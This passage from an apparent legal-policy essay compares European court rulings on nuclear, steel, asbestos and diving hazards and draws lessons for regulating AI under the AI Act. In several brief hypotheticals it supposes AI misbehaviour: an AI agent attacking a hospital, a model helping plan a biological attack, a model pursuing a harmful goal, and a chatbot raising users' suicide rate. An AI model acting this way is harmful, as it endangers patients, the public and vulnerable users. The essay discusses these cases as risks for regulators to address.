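|---|---|---|---|
| *Kalkar* | Right to life under the German constitution | Precautions that follow the latest science; reconsideration if circumstances change | The Act stayed as it was; officials kept the power to assess risk |
| *Ilva* | Charter rules on health and the environment, for one of three answers | Assessment of health effects and of all harmful emissions; suspension under the directive | Italian courts closed the furnaces |
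| *Brincat* | Right to life for the man who died; private life for the others | Effective protection and information | Compensation, and support for later claims |
| *Vilnes* | Private life | Disclosure of safety information | Payments to more divers |
| *Schmitt* | Medical devices directive | A response to evidence that a device may not comply | Different results in German and French courts |

None of these courts set a numerical limit. They added duties to assess a danger, keep precautions up to date and tell people about the risks. The Milan appeal court came closest when it found that the existing figures gave too little protection, but it did not replace them. Lawmakers or regulators had chosen the exact figures that appeared in these cases, such as one unannounced visit every five years or a standard decompression time.

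*Brincat* also shows the limits of the duty to investigate. Mr Attard's family complained that nobody had investigated his death, but the Court rejected the complaint because the dangers of asbestos were public knowledge by then and the family could have asked the authorities to act. In *Laterza and D'Errico* (2025), by contrast, the Court found that Italy had violated the right to life in its handling of a factory worker's death. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *ECtHR Rules Against Italy in Laterza and D'Errico v. Italy Case* reports that the violation was procedural, meaning that it concerned the investigation.

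The record partly supports the sceptics. The right to life decided the outcome only in *Kalkar*, which upheld an existing law, and for one family in *Brincat*. In Norway and Malta, better rules came before the judgments. But court cases are a biased sample, because nobody has a reason to sue when a legislature takes its duty to protect life seriously. It is also hard to say how much *Kalkar* influenced German officials in licensing decisions that never reached a court.

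### What carries over to AI

The duty to inform applies best to AI. Like the diving companies, AI developers have competitive reasons to keep safety information secret, and regulators can compare several companies' results. Suppose the Commission's AI Office compares the safety reports of five developers and finds that one releases models after tests that the other four would consider inadequate. *Vilnes* suggests that a public authority should share such a concern, even if experts disagree about how dangerous the models are.

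Information protects users and employees better than bystanders. A diver who learned that his decompression table was the fastest in the North Sea could refuse the dive, but a patient in a hospital that an AI agent attacks has no such choice. Information about AI can also be misused in a way that a decompression table cannot. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker, so an authority would have to publish the comparison without the method.

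*Brincat* also makes it difficult for a government to claim that it did not know about a danger. If Maltese officials should have read British medical journals in the 1970s, officials today should know about published research on AI failures, which is much easier to find. The analogy is strongest for failures that many researchers have observed independently. Medical researchers agreed by the 1970s that asbestos kills, but AI researchers still disagree about the largest dangers of AI.

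The dynamic standard in *Kalkar* suits a fast-moving technology, and it is stricter than the AI Act. Article 8 of the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which is close to the weaker standards the German court described. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks only as far as technically feasible. Under the Atomic Energy Act, if a necessary precaution was not technically feasible, that was a reason to refuse the licence.

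Applying the German standard to frontier AI would be hard, however, because it relies on a mature understanding of how a technology fails. Reactor engineers could list the ways cooling might fail, test the components and estimate how often they would break. Researchers have no comparable method for estimating how often a general-purpose model will pursue a harmful goal. A court might conclude that nobody can show such an accident to be practically inconceivable, which would rule out a licence, or that science does not yet require any particular precaution, which would leave the standard with almost no effect. The threshold of practical reason excuses uncertainty that remains after the best available inquiry, so a developer that has hardly looked for a danger should not be able to rely on it.

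*Ilva* applies in part to AI. An authority can assess an AI system's effects on health before approving it, and can later add harms that were unforeseen at first, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The same reasoning would be a good argument against exempting older AI designs from the high-risk rules indefinitely. But the emissions directive applies to an "installation", which it defines as a stationary technical unit, and general-purpose models need no permit that an authority could reconsider. Kokott also read the directive's duty to take preventive measures as covering recognised risks, not uncertain ones. The ruling on deadlines is a warning to the EU against postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules again after serious harm has come to light. But a single delay for a whole field of technology is different from repeated extensions, adding up to seven years, for one plant that was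 known to be making people ill.

The steelworks' fixed site also helped researchers gather evidence. They knew who had breathed the dust, so they could compare illness near the steelworks with illness further away. With a companion chatbot, only the company knows who the users are. Suppose one has 1 million users in a country of 80 million and raises their suicide rate from 10 to 12 per 100,000 a year, causing 20 extra deaths annually. Nobody would notice these deaths in national statistics, where there are about 8,000 suicides a year and the total varies randomly by about 90 either way. Among the users alone, 120 deaths instead of an expected 100 would be a clear warning sign, although researchers would still have to check whether the users had been more vulnerable from the start.

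A state could supply some of the missing evidence. Italian law required yearly health reports on the area around the steelworks, based partly on regional cancer registers. These reports helped to persuade the Milan judges, even though the plant appeared safe when measured against the emission limits. A similar arrangement for AI would let independent researchers link usage records with death and hospital records, under strict privacy rules that hide people's identities from the company and the public.
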